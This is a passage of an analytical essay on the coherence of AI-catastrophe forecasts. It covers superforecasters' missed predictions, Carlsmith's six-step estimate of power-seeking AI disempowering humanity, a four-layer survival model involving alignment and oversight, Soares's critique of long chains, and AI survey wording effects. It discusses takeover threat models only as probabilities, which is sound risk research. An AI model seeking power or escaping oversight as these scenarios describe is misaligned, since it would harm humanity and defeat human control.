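Luck alone is an implausible explanation. The superforecasters' probabilities imply at most a 2.3% chance of getting all four results in the table, since 2.3% is the smallest of the four probabilities. The chance would be about 1 in 32,000 if the results were independent, but they certainly were not, because the same advances in AI lay behind all four and a single surprise could have caused them together.

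Superforecasters made this mistake more than once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins, and still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. These contests overlap with the tournament, because both included the MATH benchmark. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more recent forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

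A general lack of skill does not fit the evidence very well either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions with known answers, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. The superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, but less so than the experts. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

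The superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did, which helped them on climate but hurt them on AI. Expecting little change is usually a good habit, since individual superforecasters and experts did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. But the habit fails when a technology moves quickly, and a similar habit might make people underestimate catastrophes.

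The Olympiad forecast did not depend on the link between progress and danger, because predicting whether a machine can solve six mathematics problems requires no opinion about whether AI is dangerous. Dorling's point that blame depends on how well the alternatives explain the evidence also applies. A superforecaster who greatly underestimated the danger of powerful AI would be no more likely to fail to predict the medal than one who judged the danger correctly, unless one habit of mind caused both mistakes. The medal therefore counts directly against the superforecasters' view of AI progress, but it affects their risk estimates mainly through what they believe would follow if progress turned out to be fast.

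### How far the risk estimate should move

Suppose a forecaster gives fast AI progress a probability of 10%, puts the risk of catastrophe at 1.5% if progress is slow, and puts the total risk at 2%. Writing x for the risk if progress is fast:

0.02 = 0.9 × 0.015 + 0.1 × x

This gives x = 0.065, so the forecaster is committed to a 6.5% risk if progress is fast, even if they have never thought about that case. If they learn that progress is fast, and nothing else relevant, their total estimate should rise from 2% to 6.5%. Keeping it at 2% means cutting their conditional credence by more than two thirds.

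Superforecasters may have good reason to lower this estimate. As AI advances quickly, they also see how the new systems behave and how governments respond, and some of this may be reassuring. But they should be able to say what reassured them. Otherwise the change looks ad hoc, like the extra hypotheses Biot used to defend the particle theory of light.

An Olympiad medal is only a sign of fast progress, and how strong a sign depends on beliefs that the 2.3% does not reveal. One forecaster might give the medal a probability of 14% if progress is fast and 1% if it is slow. Another might say 5% and 2%. Both pairs average to 2.3% when fast progress has a probability of 10%, but they lead to different conclusions after the medal:

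| Chance of the medal if progress is fast, and if slow | New credence in fast progress | New total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 14% and 1% | 61% | 4.5% |
| 5% and 2% | 22% | 2.6% |

The first forecaster should more than double their estimate of the risk, and the second should raise theirs by less than a third, even though both made the same failed forecast. How much each should revise depends on the conditional credences they held beforehand.

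### The conditional forecasts that exist

The tournament had no question about AI risk conditional on AI progress, but a later survey did. Hadshar reports that in the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who answered this survey gave a median probability of 0.225% to AI causing human extinction by 2100. Their median rose to 1% when they were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much, had arrived by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The figures are not quite comparable because the conditional question was about human extinction and did not specify AI as the cause.

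The superforecasters also gave a median probability of 13% to AGI by 2070. If one person held all three median views, futures with AGI by 2070 would contribute 0.13 × 1% = 0.13 percentage points to the total risk of 0.225%. The other 0.095 points would have to come from futures without AGI by 2070, which implies a risk of about 0.11% in those futures. These credences are coherent, but anyone who holds them must more than quadruple their total risk estimate, to 1%, if AGI arrives by 2070.

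McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for events that ought to change people's estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would shift their own estimates, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their extinction estimates would change if it did or did not happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how informative each question was, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

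A question about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual scored highest, at 6.3%. A question about AI systems depriving many people of basic freedoms, for instance by freezing their assets or keeping them from voting, scored 3.6%. A popular question from a forecasting platform about machines matching human intelligence scored only 0.14%. Experts cared more than superforecasters about advanced capabilities and whether developers had succeeded in making AI safe.

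These answers suggest that superforecasters had decided in advance that evidence of harm would change their minds more than evidence of capability. But the score also depends on how probable an event seems, so a question about an event that would change a forecaster's mind completely can still score low if the forecaster thinks it almost certainly won't happen. A question about revenue from deep learning came third at 1.7%, so AI progress mattered to them somewhat. The sample was also very small, at eight people.

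The closest real counterpart to the worked example comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the May and June 2026 wave, which used the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity. Respondents estimated the risk if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and if it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), also from the institute, gives the experts' medians without either condition.

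| Experts' median risk of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

If these were one person's credences and there were no other scenarios, the figures for 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress and those for 2100 a 37.5% chance, and one person couldn't coherently hold both. But the panel also has a moderate scenario, which could make the numbers consistent, and the medians may come from different experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, gave the experts' figure for rapid progress as 23%. Strictly, this was a forecast of the share of panellists who would later choose that scenario as the best match.

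The institute has also begun to collect conditional forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, it asked four leading models to predict the best score on an index of AI capabilities six months ahead. Each model's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose when it assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, and the median increase was by a factor of 1.42. Since they can answer the same questions every week, researchers should be able to check whether the models' later estimates match these conditional forecasts.

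### How the estimates moved after the miss

The 2022 and 2026 surveys used nearly the same definition of an AI catastrophe, so their answers are comparable. The superforecasters' 2026 figures below come from a forecaster who quoted the survey when revising a personal estimate of AI risk, and the experts' figures come from the institute itself.

| Median risk of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
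|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate of AI risk for 2030 rose tenfold, even though nearly half the time until then had passed. Their estimate for 2100 rose by only about an eighth. The experts' forecasts of AI progress had been more accurate, and their estimate of the risk for 2100 is now less than half what it was.

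The two surveys recruited different people, so the difference between their results does not show that experts changed their minds. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The newer panel draws on a broader group that includes AI scientists, industry leaders and economists. Changes in who took part may also have affected the superforecasters' medians, though probably less, because superforecasters are selected by track record, which is a more uniform criterion.

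Superforecasters have clearly raised their expectations of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from the same people in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. They rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, 8 of a century and 9 of a millennium. Superforecasters' average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the rise among experts. Their median probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists is now 80%, and if so, they expect this by about 2047. In 2022, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance. That forecast used an earlier deadline and a more demanding definition, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

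A large rise in expected progress and a small rise in expected catastrophe are consistent only if another estimate has also changed. In the worked example, raising the probability of fast progress from 10% to 40% should raise the total probability of catastrophe from 2% to 3.5%. If the total rises only to 2.25%, the risk given fast progress must have fallen from 6.5% to about 3.4%, assuming the risk given slow progress stays the same. Medians cannot show whether any superforecaster made such a change, or noticed making it.

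### Does the miss discredit the low estimates?

The argument that the missed forecast counts against the low risk estimates starts from the reasons participants gave. In Hadshar's summary, the first big argument in the tournament was over whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to cause a catastrophe. Sceptics said that forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record, and that the steady gains from building larger systems might stop. A low estimate that relied on slow progress has now lost much of its support. Optimists and pessimists on the panel also agreed in the 2026 survey that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. If the superforecasters' low conditional estimates come from the same habit of expecting little change, the miss counts against those as well.

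The other main argument was over whether AI would have any plausible way to kill so many people. Sceptics pointed out that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places and that humans would defend themselves. AI's gold medal in mathematics has little bearing on these points. Forecasters can also misjudge what AI can do but still predict its effects correctly. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now, even though they underestimated the technology.

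An earlier project suggests that the disagreement is mostly not about near-term progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people with opposing views worked together to find the source of their disagreement. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Questions that would be resolved by 2030 explained little of this gap, with one of the best accounting for only about 5% of it.

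The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks. These results don't support dismissing the superforecasters' low estimates on the grounds that inaccurate forecasters, such as those who missed the Olympiad result, generally see less danger, or deferring to superforecasters because of their record. The accuracy scores also combined AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so the correlations don't show whether the participants who most underestimated AI progress also gave the lowest estimates of AI risk.

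Based on the median answers in the survey after the tournament, a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070, and changed nothing else, would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.225% to 1%. The Olympiad result justifies part of this increase. But experts in the same survey put the risk at 2%, or 6% assuming AGI. To reach the experts' estimates, the superforecaster would also have to raise their conditional credence, which is how likely they think extinction is if AGI is developed.

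## Step-by-step estimates of AI catastrophe that conflict with the total

For AGI to lead to extinction, a series of events would have to happen, any of which might not. Some researchers estimate the probability of each event separately and multiply the results. The product can conflict with a direct estimate of extinction, just as 0.8 and 0.2 conflicted with 0.05, but a longer list contains more numbers that could be wrong.

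### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known step-by-step estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power against human wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The systems it considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using models of the world that accurately represent the effects of having power over people.

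| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
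| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He warns that the numbers are unstable. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

A high total requires confidence at every step. Someone who puts the total at 50% must give the six steps an average of about 89% each. Someone who puts it at 1% can give each step 46%, or accept five of Carlsmith's figures and lower the probability of disempowerment from 40% to 8%.

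In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his total had risen above 10%, without giving reasons or new figures for the steps. If the steps still accounted for the whole total, their product must have roughly doubled. Only the two steps at 40% were low enough to produce that change alone, and either would have had to rise to about 78%. Raising the first step to 100% would have brought the total only to 7.9%. He could also have raised each of the first five steps by about a seventh, or given more weight to catastrophes that skip a step, for which he had suggested adding a percentage point or two in 2021.

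His report also contains a three-step version with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Any catastrophe that meets all six conditions of the longer version also meets these three, so the three-step version should be at least as probable. But its probabilities multiply to 4.6%, while those of the six-step version multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith rounds both to 5%, and the gap is tiny compared with his uncertainty. Still, the unrounded figures are slightly incoherent, even though he tried to keep the versions consistent.

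### Four layers of safety

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways for humanity to survive:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

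They treat these as layers of safety, as in the Swiss cheese model, where an accident happens only if every layer fails. Each probability assumes that the earlier layers have failed, so multiplying the four chances of failure gives the probability of destruction. "Destruction" includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The period is a few thousand years, so a person could coherently accept a much higher total than for Carlsmith's catastrophe by 2070.

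Cappelen and colleagues calculate the total for several imaginary people. The middle columns show the probability that each layer works.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
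| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, and multiplying this difference four times makes destruction 6,561 times as likely. A hesitant pessimist, who gives every layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, is committed to a total between 32% and 81%. (The paper puts the lower end at about 24%, apparently by mistake.)

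Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because a lower total requires strong optimism about particular layers. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together at most an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the total at or below 5%, they must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance. A 50% chance for each layer is enough to reach 75%, so this requirement is fairly modest. The 80% for the plateaus is harder to defend, especially over thousands of years.

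The same total can look cautious in one model and bold in the other. The table shows what a person must believe about each step or layer if they treat them all alike.

| Total | Each of six steps happens | Each of four layers works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32% | 82% |
| 1% | 46% | 68% |
| 5% | 61% | 53% |
| 50% | 89% | 16% |

A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% can reach that figure with Carlsmith's six steps by being unsure about every step. To reach it with the four layers, the same sceptic must think each layer is about twice as likely to work as to fail. Someone who answers 50% to every question, and so expresses no opinion about AI, gets 1.6% from the six steps and 6.25% from the four layers.

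### The structure as an auxiliary hypothesis

Step-by-step estimates conflict with a direct estimate of the total only under certain assumptions about how the steps combine. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of six steps to get the total assumes that no catastrophe can bypass a step. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of four failures assumes that humanity has no other way to survive. These assumptions play the same role as auxiliary hypotheses in a failed prediction. They are easy to overlook because nobody assigns them probabilities.

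Carlsmith says that his product is a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six steps, for example if somebody built the systems out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. The product of the four layers is an upper bound, because humanity might survive in some way that is not on the list. An incomplete list can therefore explain a total above Carlsmith's product or below the four-layer product, but not the reverse. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's steps can put the total at 10% by counting catastrophes outside the list, but cannot justify a total of 1% this way. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing, their product is 6.25%. A direct estimate of 3% is then coherent if humanity has a 52% chance of surviving in some unlisted way after all four fail. A direct estimate of 10% is incoherent, and someone who keeps it must change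 at least one of the 50% figures.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, gives a reason for changing one of the estimates. Some methods of oversight would use AI to control AI, so they work only if alignment has succeeded. Suppose a person has no information about oversight and gives it a 50% chance of working, divided equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25% chance of working, and the total rises from 6.25% to 9.4% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75). Grossi describes this as an increase of about a third, but it is an increase of half. He then adds a third kind of oversight, which depends on a successful ban. This leaves a 17% chance that oversight works when everything else has failed, and gives a total of 10.4%.

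In the model, the 50% for oversight already assumes that alignment has failed, as Grossi recognises. His calculation gives people a reason to revise that 50% only if they overlooked this condition when they chose it. He also relies on the principle of indifference, which he admits is controversial. It assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no information separates them, so the result depends on how finely a person divides the possibilities, as his own move from 9.4% to 10.4% illustrates.

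Grossi's figures are also incoherent. He gives alignment a 50% chance and says that aligned AI would certainly provide oversight, so the chance of getting both must be 50%, but he puts it at 25%. He could keep his total of 9.4% by saying that aligned AI would provide oversight only half the time. Alternatively, he could keep the claim that it certainly would, along with his 50% for oversight as a whole. Oversight would then have no chance without alignment, and the total would be 12.5%.

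Unlisted survival stories, by contrast, lower the total. Grossi considers adding a fifth layer to cover all of them. If that layer has a 50% chance of holding, the total halves to 3.1%. If it instead contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the total falls to 0.39%. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for a number here, or even a range. Dorling had the same difficulty with unknown rivals to Newton's theory.

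In a commentary on Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's paper, Leonard Dung argued that their list of survival stories omits futures with many superhuman AI systems, in which the aligned ones restrain the others. They replied that they are happy to add this as a fifth story, but that a broad notion of oversight would also cover it. Adding a fifth layer at 50% gives a total probability of catastrophe of 3.1%, while widening the definition of oversight and leaving its probability at 50% gives 6.25%. The totals match only if whoever widens the definition also raises the probability of oversight to 75%.

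They also accept Dung's more general point that their total is only an upper bound, though they doubt that it is much too high. They compare their estimate to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. After listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, it would be odd if the friend missed the party for some other reason. But people know why their friends miss parties because it happens often. Grossi's examples from the history of technology are closer to the case of AI. Engineers first developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories initially refused to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for it in telephony.

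The other replies concern particular layers or the definition of destruction. Rory Svarc objected that countries have conflicting goals without destroying each other, so AI might too. Cappelen and colleagues answer that deterrence requires roughly comparable power. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that unrest over automation could lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such unrest has usually only delayed technologies, and that discontented workers in one country have little influence on another's policy. Kate Vredenburgh asked about futures in which humans survive with very low welfare, which the model counts as survival. Cappelen and colleagues grant this but think such futures are less likely than extinction, since AI systems competing for resources would have little reason to stop once they had reduced people to subsistence. A reader who counts such futures as catastrophes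 needs a higher total, even if the probability of each layer stays the same.

### Soares's objection to long chains

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Carlsmith's method produces totals that are much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he calls the mistake the multi-stage fallacy. People who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step a middling probability, which pushes the total towards 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the length of the list.

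He thinks people also fail to imagine the earlier steps coming true. If the first few do, whoever wrote the list probably understood something important, and the later steps deserve much higher probabilities than they seem to at the start. His example of the fallacy is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination.

Soares's figures for the three-step version are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick figures for the six-step version multiply to 69%, and he takes the difference as a sign that he commits the fallacy himself. The two versions conflict on the step after the incentives step, which he puts at 95% in the three-step version and 90% in the six-step version. These figures should be equal, because he gives the incentives step 100%, so assuming it should not change the probability of the next step.

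Carlsmith anticipated part of the objection in his report, where he replied that a short list or a direct estimate can hide that several things must go wrong, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. In his answer to Soares, he says that some claims really do have many parts. For example, nobody should give a middling probability to the prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. If some underlying factor connects the steps, he would make that factor its own step. In Trump's case, the factor might be whether he is an unusually effective campaigner. He considers three steps close to the minimum, because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and humanity has to fail to solve it.

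On the fifth step, Soares argues that few AI systems would be capable enough to cause a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to disempower humanity. Carlsmith partly concedes this, replying that he has been considering changing the step to reflect a closer link between the two outcomes. It is one of the two steps that could have doubled his total alone, though he has not said that a change to it explains the later revision.

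Soares also wants survival broken down into steps that must all succeed. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), an easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives it a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without all three. Dung made the same complaint about the structure of the four layers. Each side can lower the probability of the outcome it doubts by listing more conditions for it, so we can't tell whether a list is fair without a defence of its conditions.

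Estimates by people who reviewed Carlsmith's argument give Soares some support. In 2023, a group of superforecasters gave the six steps median probabilities of 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The product is about 0.2%, but their median for all six steps coming true was 1%. Another reviewer gave step probabilities that multiply to about 44%, but an overall risk of 65%. Both products are lower than the direct estimates, which is what we would expect if people doubted each step too much. But the superforecasters' medians can fail to multiply to their overall median even if every forecaster is coherent, and the second reviewer may have included catastrophes that skip a step.

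The superforecasters' figures also help show where they disagreed with Carlsmith. They gave the first three steps together twice the probability that he did, but their probability for the last three together was about a fiftieth of his. They expected powerful systems and strong incentives to build them, but thought even a trillion dollars of damage would very rarely lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

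### An estimate of 1.6%

A health economist also used Carlsmith's list to reach a much lower estimate, in an entry to a 2022 essay contest. The economist asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming that someone builds AGI. Multiplying the typical answers gave a risk of 18.7%. The economist then had a computer draw one answer at random for each step, multiply them, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. The average, taken as a geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%.

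The economist's explanation was that low answers affect the total more than high ones. A single step at 10% cuts the total by a factor of ten, and no later step can reverse this because no probability can exceed 100%. An average that ignores the spread of the answers would therefore hide how many of the possible totals are low.

A critic replied that the economist had to accept either that most of the respondents were wrong about the steps or that the risk was much higher than 1.6%. The economist chose the first, and argued that the respondents had given single numbers and ignored their uncertainty about them. The critic held that a person who is uncertain about a step should average its possible values before multiplying.

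A small example shows that the critic was right about the arithmetic. Suppose there are two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the other. The four possible products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their ordinary average is 0.25, the same as the product of the two steps' averages (0.5 × 0.5), so uncertainty about the steps has not lowered the total. The geometric mean of the odds also gives 0.5 for each step, but it gives only 0.125 for the products. Someone who adopts 0.5 for each step and 0.125 for the total is incoherent because of the method of averaging.

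The economist was right that most of the possible totals are low. In the small case, three of the four are below 0.1. But someone who doesn't know which of the four is correct has to include the 0.81, and the laws of probability then require a total of 0.25. The ordinary average of the economist's simulations roughly matched the 15% proposed by the contest's sponsor. The geometric mean may still be a good way to combine the opinions of different forecasters, but applying it separately to the steps and to the totals gives conflicting answers.

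### Dividing the blame between six steps and a total

Someone might accept all six of Carlsmith's figures, which multiply to about 5%, but directly estimate the total at 1%. Catastrophes that the six steps leave out can't explain this conflict, because including them would raise the total above 5%. At least one of the seven numbers must therefore be wrong. Strevens's rule for a bare refutation, which uses only the fact that the numbers can't all be right, gives a first estimate of how to divide the blame among them.

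Suppose each step has a second-order plausibility of 0.9, the direct estimate has 0.6, and all seven are independent. The probability that all six steps are sound is 0.9⁶, or 0.531. For the direct estimate, the rule gives

0.6 × (1 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531 × 0.6) = 0.41

The same rule lowers the probability that each step is sound from 0.9 to 0.85. The direct estimate, which has a 0.59 probability of being faulty, is therefore by far the most suspect single number. But the probability that at least one step is faulty is higher, at (1 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531 × 0.6) = 0.69.

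| What is faulty | Probability after the conflict |
|---|---|
| Only the direct estimate | 0.31 |
| Only one or more of the steps | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.28 |

The list is more likely to contain a fault than the direct estimate because small doubts about the steps add up. Each step is well supported, but before the conflict, the claim that all six are right had a plausibility of only 0.53, less than the 0.6 of the direct estimate. Replacing the 1% with 5% and changing nothing else fixes everything only if the direct estimate was the sole fault, which has a probability of 0.31. Changing just one step would be equally hasty, since each has only a 0.15 chance of being faulty.

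The result depends heavily on the number of steps. With four steps at 0.9 each, the whole list has a plausibility of 0.66, and the direct estimate is still more likely to be faulty. With five, the list's plausibility falls to 0.59, and the list becomes more likely to be faulty. Soares's objection therefore applies to second-order plausibilities too. If the person merges the six steps into three and again gives each 0.9 out of habit, the probability of a fault in the list falls to 0.48, and the probability that the direct estimate is faulty rises to 0.71. But merging the steps doesn't make them better founded. Each merged step should have a plausibility of 0.81, which leaves the original answer unchanged.

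The size of the conflict can further narrow down where the error is. To bring Carlsmith's total down to 1% by changing only the last step, the person would have to cut it from 95% to 18%, and it is hard to believe anyone could be that wrong about whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Cutting the fifth step from 40% to 8% is easier to imagine, and the superforecasters' estimate for it was even lower. If the person had instead put the total at 20% and thought the list was complete, changing a single step could not resolve the conflict, because raising either of the 40% steps, the lowest on the list, to 100% gives a total of only 13%.

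In the four-layer model, the structure may also be wrong. Suppose a person gives each layer 50% but directly estimates the total at 1%. Suppose also that the plausibility is 0.9 for each layer's estimate, 0.6 for the direct estimate, and 0.7 for the completeness assumption, which is that there are no other important survival stories. Given the conflict, the chance of being wrong is 0.55 for the direct estimate, 0.41 for the completeness assumption, and 0.14 for each layer's estimate. The chance that at least one of the four layer estimates is wrong is 0.47. A person who considered only the five stated numbers would overlook the completeness assumption, even though it is the second most likely single item to be wrong.

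### When the errors are correlated

The assumption of independence is doubtful because a single mistake, such as a general tendency to underrate AI, could make every step wrong. The table holds the plausibility of each step at 0.9 and varies the share of its chance of error that comes from a mistake common to all six.

| Source of the errors in the steps | Some step is faulty | Direct estimate is faulty |
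|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Half from a shared mistake | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Entirely a shared mistake | 0.22 | 0.87 |

Shared mistakes concentrate the errors in fewer cases, which makes the list as a whole more plausible and the direct estimate more likely to be at fault. But a shared mistake distorts the product more when it occurs. If someone overstates each of the six probabilities by 10%, the product is 77% too high.

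The steps and the direct estimate may also share mistakes. Suppose that the list of steps has a 0.7 chance of being sound if the direct estimate is sound, up from 0.53, while its overall chance of being sound stays the same. Given the conflict, the probability that both are faulty is then 0.50, compared with 0.28 if they were independent, so correcting only one of them is less likely to be enough.

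The bare rule probably overstates this effect. Carlsmith's central estimate varied with his mood, and a gloomy mood would presumably raise a direct estimate too. But an error that moves both estimates in the same direction tends to keep them close, so a large gap is some evidence that their errors have different causes.

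## AI survey answers that change with the wording of the question

Survey researchers often give different groups of people different wordings of a question to test whether the wording changes the answers. The groups' answers can conflict even though no respondent has contradicted themselves.

The best-known AI survey of this kind comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 results are the latest available. Katja Grace, who leads the group, wrote in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2024 results were coming soon.

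### Every task and every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of the people contacted. The survey assigned question wordings at random, so the groups that received different wordings should differ only by chance.

Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the combined forecast for occupations was much later.

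| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 2022 survey had a similar gap, with a 50% chance forecast by 2060 under one wording and by 2164 under the other. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a gap in the 2016 survey too, in which researchers gave full automation an even chance of arriving within 122 years.

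To conclude that one of the dates must be wrong, we need several auxiliary assumptions, and most of them are open to doubt:

- *Both groups had the same event in mind.* Respondents may have thought of physical work when they considered occupations but not when they considered tasks. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them not to.
- *Both groups assumed the same conditions.* Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
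- *The surrounding questions were neutral.* Before dating full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
- *The summary figures represent the answers.* Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls.

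The condition about science probably explains little, because it would delay the date by 69 years only if respondents thought a major disruption very likely. The curve fitting matters most for dates as distant as 2116, since many respondents gave probabilities only for years up to about 50 years ahead. But the 10% dates are well within that range and also differ, so the curve fitting can't be the whole explanation. That leaves different interpretations and the list of occupations as the most likely explanations. Researchers could test the list separately, as Mayo recommends for auxiliaries, by also putting it before the question about tasks.

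If one of the answers is at fault, 2116 looks like the weaker one, since forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, that date moved by 48 years, while the date for tasks moved by 13. This makes it look less stable only if the change is measured in years, because the expected wait shortened by a little over a third in both cases.

Answers also differed when the questions asked about the same event in different ways. Half of the respondents gave the probability that machines would reach a milestone by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which the probability would reach certain levels. Someone with a settled opinion could answer either question from the same curve of probability over time. But for machines that can do every task, people who gave probabilities put a 50% chance 34 years ahead, while people who gave years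 put it 17 years ahead.

A misunderstanding about the event can't easily explain the difference between these answers, so the faulty assumption is probably that the format is neutral. Grace and colleagues give both formats equal weight only because nobody knows which is more accurate, so their 2047 date is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

### When a group is incoherent

A group's medians can conflict even when every member is coherent, as may have happened with the superforecasters' answers about Carlsmith's six steps. Suppose three people hold these credences:

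| | Powerful AI | Catastrophe, given powerful AI | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Carla | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Each person's credence in catastrophe is the product of their other two credences, so nobody has to change their mind. But the median credence in catastrophe is 0.09, while the other two medians multiply to 0.25. It is a mistake to treat the three medians as one person's opinions. Using averages doesn't help, since the average credence in catastrophe is about 0.14.

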